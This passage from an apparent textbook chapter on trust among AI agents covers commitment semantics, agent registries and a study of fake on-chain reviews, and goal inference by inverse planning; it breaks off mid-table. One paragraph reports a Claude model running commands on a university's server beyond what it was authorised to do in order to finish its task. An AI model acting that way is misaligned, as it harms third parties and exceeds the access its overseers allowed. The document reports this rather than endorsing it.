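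Wooldridge illustrates this with an eight-line program. It sets x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. Then it adds 1 to x until x passes 6, and makes the announcement. He says the proof that the program conforms is lengthy but straightforward.

Testing is possible in principle, but the tester needs the program's code, which a competitor has no reason to hand over. The condition is also very strict, because a program can know only what its own state guarantees. A merchant's program can know what is in its order book, but it can hardly know that a parcel will arrive on Wednesday. A program that passes the test may still report only some of the truths it knows. For example, a booking agent could conform while mentioning only its sponsor's flights.

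In practice, developers often ignored the problem. JADE, a toolkit for building agents, offers message types based on FIPA's but does not implement their definitions, as Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) note in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*. An add-on described in the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* does check messages for consistency, for instance by stopping an agent from sending an "inform" message that contains an action instead of a statement. Such a check can't show whether the sender believes the statement.

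### Meaning as a public commitment

Even if a buyer could verify a seller's sincerity, that might not be what she needs. *Multiagent Systems* describes a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday. If the shipment doesn't arrive then, knowing that the merchant sincerely expected it to doesn't help the customer. The merchant may have been mistaken, lied, or been unsure and said it to close the deal. The customer could not tell which without auditing the merchant's databases.

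In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh defines messages by what they commit the sender to. He points out that raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, whether or not the person meant to bid, and that pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge to the buyer's card. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that a sender makes three claims with each message and is committed to all three.

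| Claim | When an agent informs | When an agent promises |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What it says is true. | What it promises will happen. |
| Subjective | It believes what it says. | It intends to do what it promises. |
| Practical | It has reason to know. | It can make the promised thing happen. |

In a promise, the subjective claim is about willingness and the practical claim is about ability, so Singh's scheme keeps the distinction between goal trust and capability trust. But Singh accepts that agents in open systems can't safely tell whether another agent is sincere, except perhaps when that agent contradicts itself. He expects designers to base trading rules mainly on the objective and practical claims.

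McBurney and Parsons, in *Engineering Democracy in Open Agent Systems*, agree that a clever enough agent can fake any required state of mind. But they argue that this is harder if others may demand reasons for its public statements, because an insincere agent then has to invent a set of arguments that support one another and survive attack. This requirement probably hinders present-day agents less than it would have hindered earlier programs, because language models can easily produce plausible reasons.

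### One commitment, from offer to breach

In the form that Chopra and colleagues describe, a commitment has four parts. A debtor commits to a creditor to bring about some result if some condition comes true. Suppose that an airline's sales agent offers the traveller a seat to Mumbai for $400. The airline is the debtor and the traveller is the creditor:

C(airline, traveller, she pays $400 by 18:00 on Friday, she has a confirmed ticket within an hour of paying)

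The commitment then goes through three stages:

1. The offer creates it. The airline doesn't owe her a ticket yet, and if she never pays, the offer lapses and nobody is at fault.
2. Her payment triggers it. If she pays at noon on Thursday, the airline owes her a ticket by 13:00.
3. The airline meets the commitment if the ticket arrives by 13:00, and breaches it otherwise.

Under FIPA's definition, an airline that took a customer's money and sent nothing might still have followed the standard, as long as its statement about its intentions was sincere, but under Singh's it is in breach whatever it intended. Singh also lets debtors cancel commitments, though their other commitments to the creditor or to the group in which they trade can restrict this. For example, a market's rules might require an airline that cancels to refund the fare.

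Commitments also leave the parties more freedom than a fixed sequence of steps. As *Multiagent Systems* points out, if a protocol requires the merchant to ship the goods before the customer pays, a customer who pays early violates it. She may have a good reason, such as wanting to count the expense in this year's taxes, and the merchant is hardly worse off. If she has only committed to pay by a certain date, she can pay early.

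The parties need to agree in advance which messages create which commitments. For example, a shop that quotes a price is usually offering to sell at that price, whereas a broker who quotes a share price is only reporting the last trade.

### The case for commitments

The method works however the agents are designed. The airline's sales agent may be a language model, a 20-year-old script or a clerk, and the traveller applies the same test to all of them. She needs only the offer, proof of payment and the time. A judge or a marketplace can reach the same verdict from the same evidence, so the verdict can be a basis for refunds and penalties. She also doesn't need to know why the airline failed, because it is in breach whether its website crashed or it sold her seat to someone who offered more.

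Chopra and colleagues brought together nine researchers who took different approaches but agreed that messages in open systems must be defined using social concepts instead of mental ones, that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for such systems, and that commitments are an important part of the alternative. Several of the nine had developed commitment-based languages themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their arguments.

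The main difficulty is that the traveller has to decide at noon whether to pay, but can't recognise a breach until 13:00 on Thursday. Frank Dignum, one of the nine, objected that commitments move the problem elsewhere, because the relation between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is not well defined. Amit Chopra replied that commitments were meant to define what counts as a failure, not to determine behaviour, and that whether an agent keeps them depends on its internal design.

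That reply is fair, but it means commitments can't replace trust in the debtor. The traveller still has to use the airline's goals, its record or the penalties it faces to predict whether it will deliver. Commitments make the prediction easier, because she only needs to know whether the airline will send one ticket by one o'clock, not everything it wants.

### What commitments leave out

A promise covers only what its terms mention. The airline could meet its commitment with a ticket that has a 20-hour stopover and no luggage allowance. The traveller can add terms to rule these out, but she can't foresee every unwelcome ticket that would satisfy the terms. An agent that shared her goals would fill the gaps in her favour, so the less complete the terms are, the more goal trust she needs.

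A commitment's terms may also leave out harm to other people. Jamal Bentahar, another of the nine, observed that agents can fulfil their commitments through unauthorised actions, or while breaking rules they never committed to. The Claude model that ran commands on a university's server did so to finish the calculations in its task, and it would have met a commitment to finish them. The university was not the creditor, and no promise to the user would have protected it. A marketplace can require every member to commit to general rules, but this protects outsiders only if the rules mention them and someone enforces them.

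Some breaches are hard to observe. Chopra and colleagues note that messages can cross, so that a customer infers that a merchant is committed to delivering while the merchant infers that it is not. This could happen if the airline withdrew its offer just as the traveller paid. Chopra and Singh have worked out rules to prevent such mismatches. Promises not to do something are harder to deal with. If the airline promises to keep the traveller's passport number private and then sells it, she may never find out.

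Secrecy also weakens penalties. Suppose an agent can earn $50 by selling the passport number, with a 2% chance of anyone finding out. A penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds $2,500, since 2% of $2,500 is $50. The agent must also be able to pay, and it or its owner must care about paying. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, two more of the nine, accept that nobody can force autonomous agents to keep their commitments. They suggest using sanctions and the spread of bad reputations to encourage agents to keep them.

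Finally, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubt that commitments alone are enough to describe a negotiation or a vote, and think designers may also need the idea of institutional power. For example, an airline's agent may offer a fare that it has no authority to offer. Before relying on the offer, the traveller needs to know which company the agent represents and whether the agent's promises bind that company.

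### What agents now declare about themselves

Much recent work on open systems starts with identity. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents built on different platforms find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file listing its name, address and claimed skills. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), A2A defines how agents communicate but leaves decisions about trust to the applications built on it.

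Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose a directory modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. They want it to show who an agent is, what it can do, and whether others can verify its identity. An agent's entry lists its name, network address, certificates and capabilities, and the directory filters out agents whose registration has expired or been revoked. "Trust" here mostly means confidence that an agent is the one it claims to be. The traveller could use the directory to confirm that she has reached the airline's real sales agent. This would protect her against impostors, but not against a real agent that steers her to the most expensive seat.

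Agent cards and directory entries do not have to state an agent's goals. Adding a field for them would not help much, since a dishonest agent could write "serves the customer" as easily as an honest one. Claims about capability can be false too, as Zhang and colleagues warn, but a customer can often test them by giving the agent a small task.

### A public register for agents

ERC-8004 goes further than A2A. It is a standard for recording information about agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It came into use on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on 29 January 2026. As Xiong and colleagues explain, it has three parts:

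- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token of ownership. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can submit a score with two labels, such as "uptime" or "success rate". They may attach proof that they paid the agent, but don't have to.
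- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the work and lose a deposit if it reports falsely. It might also use a cryptographic proof or secure hardware to show that a computation ran correctly.

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, along with the files those entries linked to, transaction fees and related payments. They could not study the Validation Registry because they found none operating on these networks.

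| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
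| Median cost of submitting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a descriptive file, and people had registered almost half of the agents there in batches. Even the small shares in the table's second row include listed services that may not work.

The feedback was worse. Reviewers used the score for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and even revenue in dollars, so an average over all of them means little. The registry also allows scores of almost any size, and its summary function takes a plain average. A single reviewer can therefore move an agent with n reviews to any target by submitting:

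score = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, with an average score of 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but would not stop people from adding several perfect scores. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, with that limit, the median agent would need one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. They suggest using the median score instead of the average, since an attacker would then have to control about half of the reviews.

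Few reviewers seem to have been customers. The payments linked to these agents mostly use a digital dollar called USDC, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent any USDC transfer of the relevant kind during the study. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by grouping those whose accounts had first received money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a company might set up accounts for several honest testers. But many of the largest groups also went from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

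The designers of ERC-8004 anticipated part of this. In the specification, they warn against averaging everyone's feedback and expect users to choose reviewers they trust or rely on outside services that calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues found that the services needed to judge reviewers had not yet emerged. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a false score. The sums were small, and the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, though that was 259 times the cost of a review.

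### Which kind of trust each registry can support

The Identity Registry supports neither capability trust nor goal trust on its own. It gives each agent a name to which others can attach promises and complaints. The services listed in an agent's file are only claims. The name also doesn't reliably identify the same owner over time, because an owner can transfer the token to someone else. The old feedback stays with the token, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation without having earned it.

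The Reputation Registry could in principle support both kinds of trust, because a customer can report incompetence or disloyalty. Several of the specification's example labels, such as uptime, response time and success rate, concern capability. Reviewers also use labels such as "trust" and "counterparty", which may concern goals, but no one has defined them. The registry is currently weak evidence of either an agent's capabilities or its goals.

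Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would bring the registry closer to Singh's idea, since each review would concern a particular deal rather than an agent in general. Sellers could still buy from themselves to earn good reviews, but it would cost them more. Customers would still have to interpret a bad review, which might reflect a broken booking page or a bribe.

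The Validation Registry mainly supports capability trust, because a validator checks whether an agent did a piece of work correctly. For some tasks, it could also reduce the need for goal trust. If a validator repeats the traveller's search and finds the same flight at half the price, she can reject the agent's recommendation without knowing whether the agent was careless or disloyal. She would learn less from a cryptographic proof, which could show that the agent ran the program it claimed to run even if that program favours a sponsor. Neither check would reveal whether the agent later sold her passport number.

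## How another agent's goals can be inferred from what it does

Before accepting an agent's promise, the traveller has to predict whether the agent will keep it, which is easier if she knows what the agent wants. She can't look up its goals, but she may be able to infer them from its past choices. People do this all the time. If a woman in the street suddenly turns and runs back the way she came, onlookers may conclude that she has changed her mind about where to go. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have turned this reasoning into methods that a program can carry out.

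### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer who has seen the actions can work back to the goal in three steps:

1. She lists the goals the agent might have and decides how likely each one was before it acted.
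2. For each goal, she works out how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as this one did.
3. She multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule, where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The second step needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its goals into actions. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent usually, but not always, picks the better action. They make the chance of each action proportional to e^(b × value), where the value is how well the action serves the goal and b is how reliably the agent picks the better one.

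Suppose that an agent is walking along a corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other, and that the observer thinks both goals are equally likely. At each step, the agent moves toward its goal with probability e^b/(1 + e^b). With b = 2, this is 0.88, so it moves the wrong way with probability 0.12. A step toward A is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the agent wants A as it is if the agent wants B. After three steps toward A, the odds are:

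e² × e² × e² = e⁶ ≈ 403 to 1

The observer can be 99.8% sure that the agent wants A. How much she learns depends on how reliable she assumes the agent is.

| b | Chance that each step is toward the goal | Odds for A after three steps toward A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 20 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 403 to 1 |

Her starting beliefs matter too. If she had thought there was only a 1% chance that the agent wanted A, the same three steps at b = 2 would have raised it to 80%. The direction of each step also matters. With even starting odds, if one of the three steps had been toward B, it would have cancelled one of the others and left odds of only 7.4 to 1 in favor of A.

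A choice that hardly matters to the agent is weak evidence about its goals. Every step in the example matters equally, but if the better step's advantage were only a tenth as large, three steps toward A would give odds of e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1.

An action is evidence about an agent's goals only if different goals would make the action more or less likely. So the buyer learned nothing about the postcard seller's honesty from its fifty small sales. The traveller learns much more from one booking where the agent earns no commission on the cheapest flight.

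### Whether people reason this way

Baker and colleagues wanted to explain how people understand each other, so they compared their calculations with human judgements. They told 16 participants that the animations showed intelligent aliens moving around simple mazes, each heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some mazes, a wall with a gap in the middle stood between the alien and the goals. If the alien walked round the wall, participants thought it was probably not going to B, since the gap would have been a short cut to B. When the wall had no gap, the same path did not make B seem less likely. Both the participants' judgments and the model's inferences therefore depended on the paths the alien could have taken but didn't.

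The best version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal on the way. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved toward did almost as well, at 0.96. Their predictions differed in only a few cases, mostly where the latest move fitted two goals and the earlier path favoured one of them.

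A later experiment gives better evidence for inverse planning. Participants watched an alien travel to the same place from several starting points, and in some mazes it always made a detour through the same spot. They then predicted its route from a new starting point. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for a stop on the way, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the simple rule. So people seem to use the goals they infer to predict behaviour in situations they haven't seen, which is what a trustor needs to do.

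However, the stop-on-the-way model matched participants' judgments much less well than the changing-goal model when they looked back on a whole path and judged what the alien had wanted earlier. The observer has to know what kind of goals to consider, because the calculation doesn't determine this. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the experiments measured how well the models agreed with people, not how accurately they inferred the goals of real agents.

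Inverse planning relies on assumptions about the design of the observed agent. In the maze studies, the assumptions were that the agent sees the whole maze, wants to keep its journey short, chooses better moves more often than worse ones, and ends up where it meant to go. Participants probably made similar assumptions without being told to. Even infants of six to twelve months expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal, and to find a new one when the obstacles change.

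### Beliefs and attitudes to others

A booking agent may choose an expensive flight because it wrongly believes the cheap one is full. An observer can allow for this by treating each combination of a goal and a belief as a separate hypothesis. Suppose the traveller starts out 80% confident that her agent is trying to save her money, with a one in ten chance that such an agent has outdated information and sees only the expensive flight. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it wants commission, which only the expensive flight pays. It buys the expensive flight. With b = 2, the calculation is:

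| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of buying the expensive flight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save money and knows about the cheap flight | 72% | 0.12 | 25% |
| Wants to save money but thinks the cheap flight is full | 8% | 1 | 23% |
| Wants the commission | 20% | 0.88 | 52% |

Evidence about what an agent knew can be as useful as evidence about what it did. If she then learns from the agent's browsing history that it had just seen the cheap flight on sale, she can rule out the middle row, and the probability that it wants commission rises to 67%.

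An observer who already knows an agent's goal can use its actions to learn about the world instead. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) gives an example in which Iraq buys anthrax to attack American troops. The United States has vaccinated the troops but, for ethical reasons, has never run controlled tests of the vaccine. Iraq may have, in which case its purchase is some evidence that the vaccine doesn't work. The method assumes that the agent acts rationally, and that everyone started with the same beliefs and differs only in what they have since observed. The second assumption is hard to defend in an open system, where agents may have learned from quite different data.

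A trustor often cares more about whether an agent wants to help her than about which object it is pursuing. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to goals of this kind, such as helping someone climb a hill or getting in their way. In a simple representation, a helper values whatever brings the other agent closer to her goal, and a hinderer values whatever moves her further from it. The observer can then apply Bayes' rule as before, but she has to infer both agents' goals together, because she can't tell whether pushing a box is helpful without knowing where its owner wants it.

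### From a list of goals to a reward function

A short list of goals is often too crude. Most travellers want a flight that is both cheap and short, but they differ in how much more they would pay for a shorter one. Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the list with a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. It starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program is given a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total.

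Suppose an agent always picks the option with the highest reward, and its reward for a flight is:

reward = −price − w × hours

Suppose an agent that books flights will pay up to w dollars for each hour it saves. It picks a nine-hour flight for $450 over a 14-hour flight for $400, paying $50 to save five hours, so w is at least 10. Later, it refuses to pay an extra $120 to save four hours, so w is at most 30. An observer can predict that it would pay $25 to save five hours but not $200, although it has never faced either choice.

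The traveller could add a term for the commission that each flight pays the agent's owner. If the agent's choices made sense only when that term had a positive weight, she would have reason to stop trusting its goals. She could also learn from the size of the weight how much of her money the agent would give up for each dollar of commission.

Real agents are rarely so consistent. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that agents either act optimally or make random errors, with serious errors less likely than minor ones. The second assumption is the one Baker and colleagues represent with b. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the observer applies the earlier formula with a reward function in place of the goal, and gets a range of plausible weights instead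 of a single answer.

The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation. To judge how well a reward function explains a long series of actions, the observer first has to work out how an agent with that reward function should behave in every situation it might reach. She has to repeat this for every reward function she considers, which quickly becomes impossible as tasks get more complicated.

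### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also thought that random errors were the wrong way to model an agent's mistakes. In one of their tasks, an agent moves through a maze to collect a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its only key on the nearest door, then find a second locked door behind it. The agent took a sensible step toward the gem but didn't plan far enough ahead, so its mistake wasn't random.

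Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, assumes that the agent plans a little, acts on the plan, and then plans again. Each time it plans, it looks at a limited number of possible situations and heads for the most promising one it has found. The limit varies at random, and the search itself involves some chance. The observer follows this process in four steps:

1. She starts with a set of guesses, each of which gives the agent one possible goal.
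2. For each guess, she simulates a short plan that an agent with that goal might make.
3. When the agent moves, she gives more weight to guesses whose plans predicted the move. She extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected.
4. If a few guesses have nearly all the weight, she replaces the unlikely ones. She may also bring back a goal that she dropped earlier.

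This saves a lot of work, because she never has to find the best route to every goal from every position. She can also infer an agent's goal from a failed attempt. If the agent spends its only key on the first door to the blue gem, she can infer that it wants the gem, even though the agent can no longer reach it. This is promising for a trustor, who could in principle see that a clumsy booking agent was trying to find the cheapest flight when it got stuck, and so lower her trust in its capabilities without doubting its goals.

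Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The ordinary version had limited computing time. The other had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given all the paths in advance and could concentrate its computing on the situations that came up. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first from three quarters of the path.

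| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Ordinary version | Version that saw the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the second and fourth tasks, the ordinary version did no better than guessing because it ran out of time before finding out how the agent ought to behave. So the new method did better on these tasks mainly because it needs less computation. On the server task, it took an average of 28 seconds per step, compared with almost 18 minutes. When computation was not a problem, as in the taxi task or for the version with advance knowledge, the older approach was more accurate by this stage. But after only a quarter of the path, the new method beat even the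 version with advance knowledge on every task except the server attacks.

The new method also agreed better with people's judgements. Eight volunteers judged the agent's goal at regular intervals along ten paths through the gem maze, six of which included mistakes or failures. The new method's correlation with their average judgements was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the version that was given the paths in advance. On one path, the agent went back for a key it had missed. People and the new method inferred that the agent's goal must be a gem behind another door, but the older approach treated turning back as a random error. This was a small pilot, and agreement with eight people doesn't show that either method was right.

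The imperfect paths in the accuracy tests came from the same kind of planner that the new method assumes, which probably raised its accuracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested the method on paths made by five people. It ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem mazes and 73% of the word puzzles. Its accuracy fell further on paths from some of the artificial planners that differed from the one it assumes.

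The method therefore makes more specific assumptions than inverse planning does. It assumes that the agent looks ahead by searching, estimates its distance from the goal in a way the observer can imitate, and keeps to a single final goal from a known list, but few booking agents are guaranteed to do all three.

### Observers that learn from examples

A program can also learn how agents behave instead of being told. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what simulated agents moving around small grids would do next. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, and another summarised its behaviour in the current one. A third part used both summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it would end up collecting.

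ToMnet learned what agents in general tend to do by observing many of them, without being given Bayes' rule or a theory of planning. It could then adjust its predictions to a new agent after a few episodes. It also learned to predict that an agent with limited sight would return to where an object used to be if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this work as the neural approach to theory of mind, alongside a Bayesian approach and one based on recursive reasoning, in which agents reason about each other's reasoning.

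A learned observer doesn't need its designer to describe how agents plan, but it relies on the next agent resembling those in its training data. It also needs a lot of that data, which a traveller who meets a new sales agent doesn't have. Researchers have since trained networks to recognise goals quickly and accurately, but each network still needs examples from the particular kind of task it will observe.

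### Language models as observers

Language models have learned from an enormous number of descriptions of people pursuing goals, so they might be able to infer goals without special training. Researchers have mostly tested them with stories about false beliefs, in which something changes while a character isn't looking and the model has to say what the character now thinks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, some researchers thought theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language, but others soon disputed this. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better than chance on stories from ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult ones.

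*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most authors who have studied the question are sceptical. But much of the work it reviews is on older models and may not tell us much about the best current ones. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of task. They found large differences in performance and persistent trouble with some kinds of reasoning.

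Answering questions about stories is different from what the traveller wants to do, which is to infer a goal from a list of actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. They gave models a formal description of a task, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck, with some or all of the actions an agent had taken and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. The models had to score each goal and return the most likely one, or several if they were tied.

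The researchers compared the models with a traditional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that any agent must take to reach a particular goal. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks observed so far. If an agent has taken three of the four landmark actions for one goal and two of the five for another, the scores are 0.75 and 0.4. This method assumes little about how well the agent plans, since even a clumsy agent must take every landmark action to succeed. But the program needs a complete and correct description of the task.

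In the table, a method is accurate if the true goal is among those it returns. Precision is lower if it also returns other goals, so a method that returns the true goal and one other has 50% precision on that problem.

| Observer | Accuracy with 10% of the actions | Accuracy with all actions | Precision with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
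| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, did about as well as the landmark program when given every action. Its lead when given few actions is less impressive because it returned almost five goals on average, which made it more likely to include the right one. GPT-4o did no better with ten times as many actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and didn't use the actions it was given.

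More surprisingly, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, did worse than GPT-OSS-20B. This may be because GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more before answering. The instructions required models to write their scores before their reasons, so that the reasons could not influence the scores. But GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,800 tokens per problem when it saw every action, compared with about 1,100 for GPT-5.4, which suggests that it did a lot of reasoning before it began its answer. If so, the test probably underestimates how well GPT-5.4 could do with more reasoning. Extra reasoning isn't always enough, though, since Qwen 3.5-9B produced about 18,000 tokens per problem and often returned no answer.

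The models' explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4o once wrote that none of the possible goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. In other cases, it identified the relevant evidence and then gave scores that didn't reflect it. A traveller who asked such a model why it distrusted a sales agent might get a convincing reason that had played no part in its judgement.

Language models can infer people's goals more easily when people talk about what they want. In the pilot study by Debnath and colleagues, all four models gave the same goals as Debnath for the professor and the student, Alex, after their first conversation. Alex wanted a place as a doctoral student, and the professor wanted a capable student. After Alex missed his second deadline, only the answers from Gemma 2, the smallest of the four models, still matched Debnath's completely. Mixtral's answers matched on only a few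 points.

GPT-4o did detect the change in Alex's goal, but Alex had announced that he was leaving for a job in industry. Its answer also included an invented detail, that the professor had asked for a clear methodology. Debnath and colleagues conclude that people should treat such models as sources of advice, not of truth. They also had the models play the professor or the student and plan how to win the other's trust, and the plans were sensible. An honest adviser could use this skill, but a dishonest agent could also use it to show trustors what they hope to see.

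### Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse planning uses evidence consistently, but someone has to supply the possible goals and the probability of each action under each goal. Language models can suggest goals for almost any situation, but they often combine evidence badly. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) combines the two approaches. A language model proposes hypotheses and estimates how likely the agent's actions would be under each one, and the method then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is. The combination did better than language models alone and came close to the best possible answers on one task. It helped even with small models that usually do poorly at theory of mind.

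*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar method to agents that can see only part of their surroundings. The program's model of the agent starts with the belief that a missing object could be in any possible location, and the program updates this belief as the agent looks around. A language model estimates how likely each action would be for an agent with a given goal and set of beliefs. The program combines these estimates and picks the goal that best explains the whole search.

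A person still has to decide which beliefs and goals such a program should consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also automated this choice in *AutoToM*. Their program starts with the simplest model that could answer a question and adds beliefs, goals or earlier events only if the answer remains too uncertain.

One of AutoToM's examples is about a florist called Kavya, who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she thinks they are fresh. It first models only the state of the roses and what Kavya might have seen, and gives each answer a probability of 50%. It then adds her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, so she presumably thinks they are fresh.

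AutoToM used GPT-4o for its estimates, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o on its own. Over five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly and GPT-4o 63.4%. The largest gain was on a set with exceptionally long descriptions, where GPT-4o scored 44% and AutoToM 75.5%. When people chose which beliefs and goals to consider, AutoToM's overall score was only slightly higher, at 82.7%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gain might be smaller with a newer one that makes fewer mistakes on its own.

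The program decides when to stop by weighing its uncertainty against the number of mental states it has to consider. With the settings in the Kavya example and two mental states, it would answer a yes-or-no question once it gave one answer a probability of about 64%. That may be reasonable for a quiz, but the buyer of the $5,000 painting needed to be more than 91% sure that the seller would deliver. A trustor could set a stricter limit, but the program could still be wrong when its certainty is high. Its developers report that it sometimes considers irrelevant hypotheses or misjudges how likely an action is.

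These combined methods have no explicit value for b and no search limit. Their behavioural model is whatever the language model has learned about how people with certain goals and beliefs tend to act. This works well for Kavya, who behaves as most florists would. The traveller could use it on an airline's sales agent only by assuming that the agent pursues its goals much as a person would.

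## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from abilities

An observer's inferences about an agent's goals depend on her behavioural model. In the corridor example, she assumed the agent usually moves toward its goal. The same three steps toward A support quite different conclusions under other assumptions.

| b | What the observer assumes | Chance that each step is toward the goal | Odds after three steps toward A |
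|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent usually does what serves its goal | 88% | 403 to 1 for A |
| 0.2 | The agent does little better than chance | 55% | 1.8 to 1 for A |
| −2 | The agent reliably does the opposite of what it wants | 12% | 403 to 1 for B |

A longer record would help her only partly. If the agent keeps moving toward A 88% of the time, she can reject b = 0.2, because such an agent would wander more. But an agent that wants A with b = 2 behaves exactly like one that wants B with b = −2, so she can't tell them apart however many steps she watches. If she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that b is −2, her confidence that the agent wants A can never rise above 99%.

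An agent can do the opposite of what it wants. For example, a walker who wants to reach B but holds the map upside down would walk away from B.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, limits and biases. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation:

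p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have never come up, and exactly how its environment works. She can already predict every action, so watching the agent would teach her nothing more. She still has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R from the policy π, which is like working out two numbers from their product.

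Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. The proof is short:

1. Choose any policy π and any reward function R.
2. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Then p(R) = π, so R fits the behaviour.

Since R could be any reward function, the behaviour doesn't rule any out. The planner in the proof is strange because it ignores the agent's goals, but the observer needs a reason other than the agent's behaviour to reject it.

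Armstrong and Mindermann describe three trivial explanations that fit any policy. The table shows each one for a booking agent that always buys the sponsored flight.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing, and buys sponsored flights anyway. |
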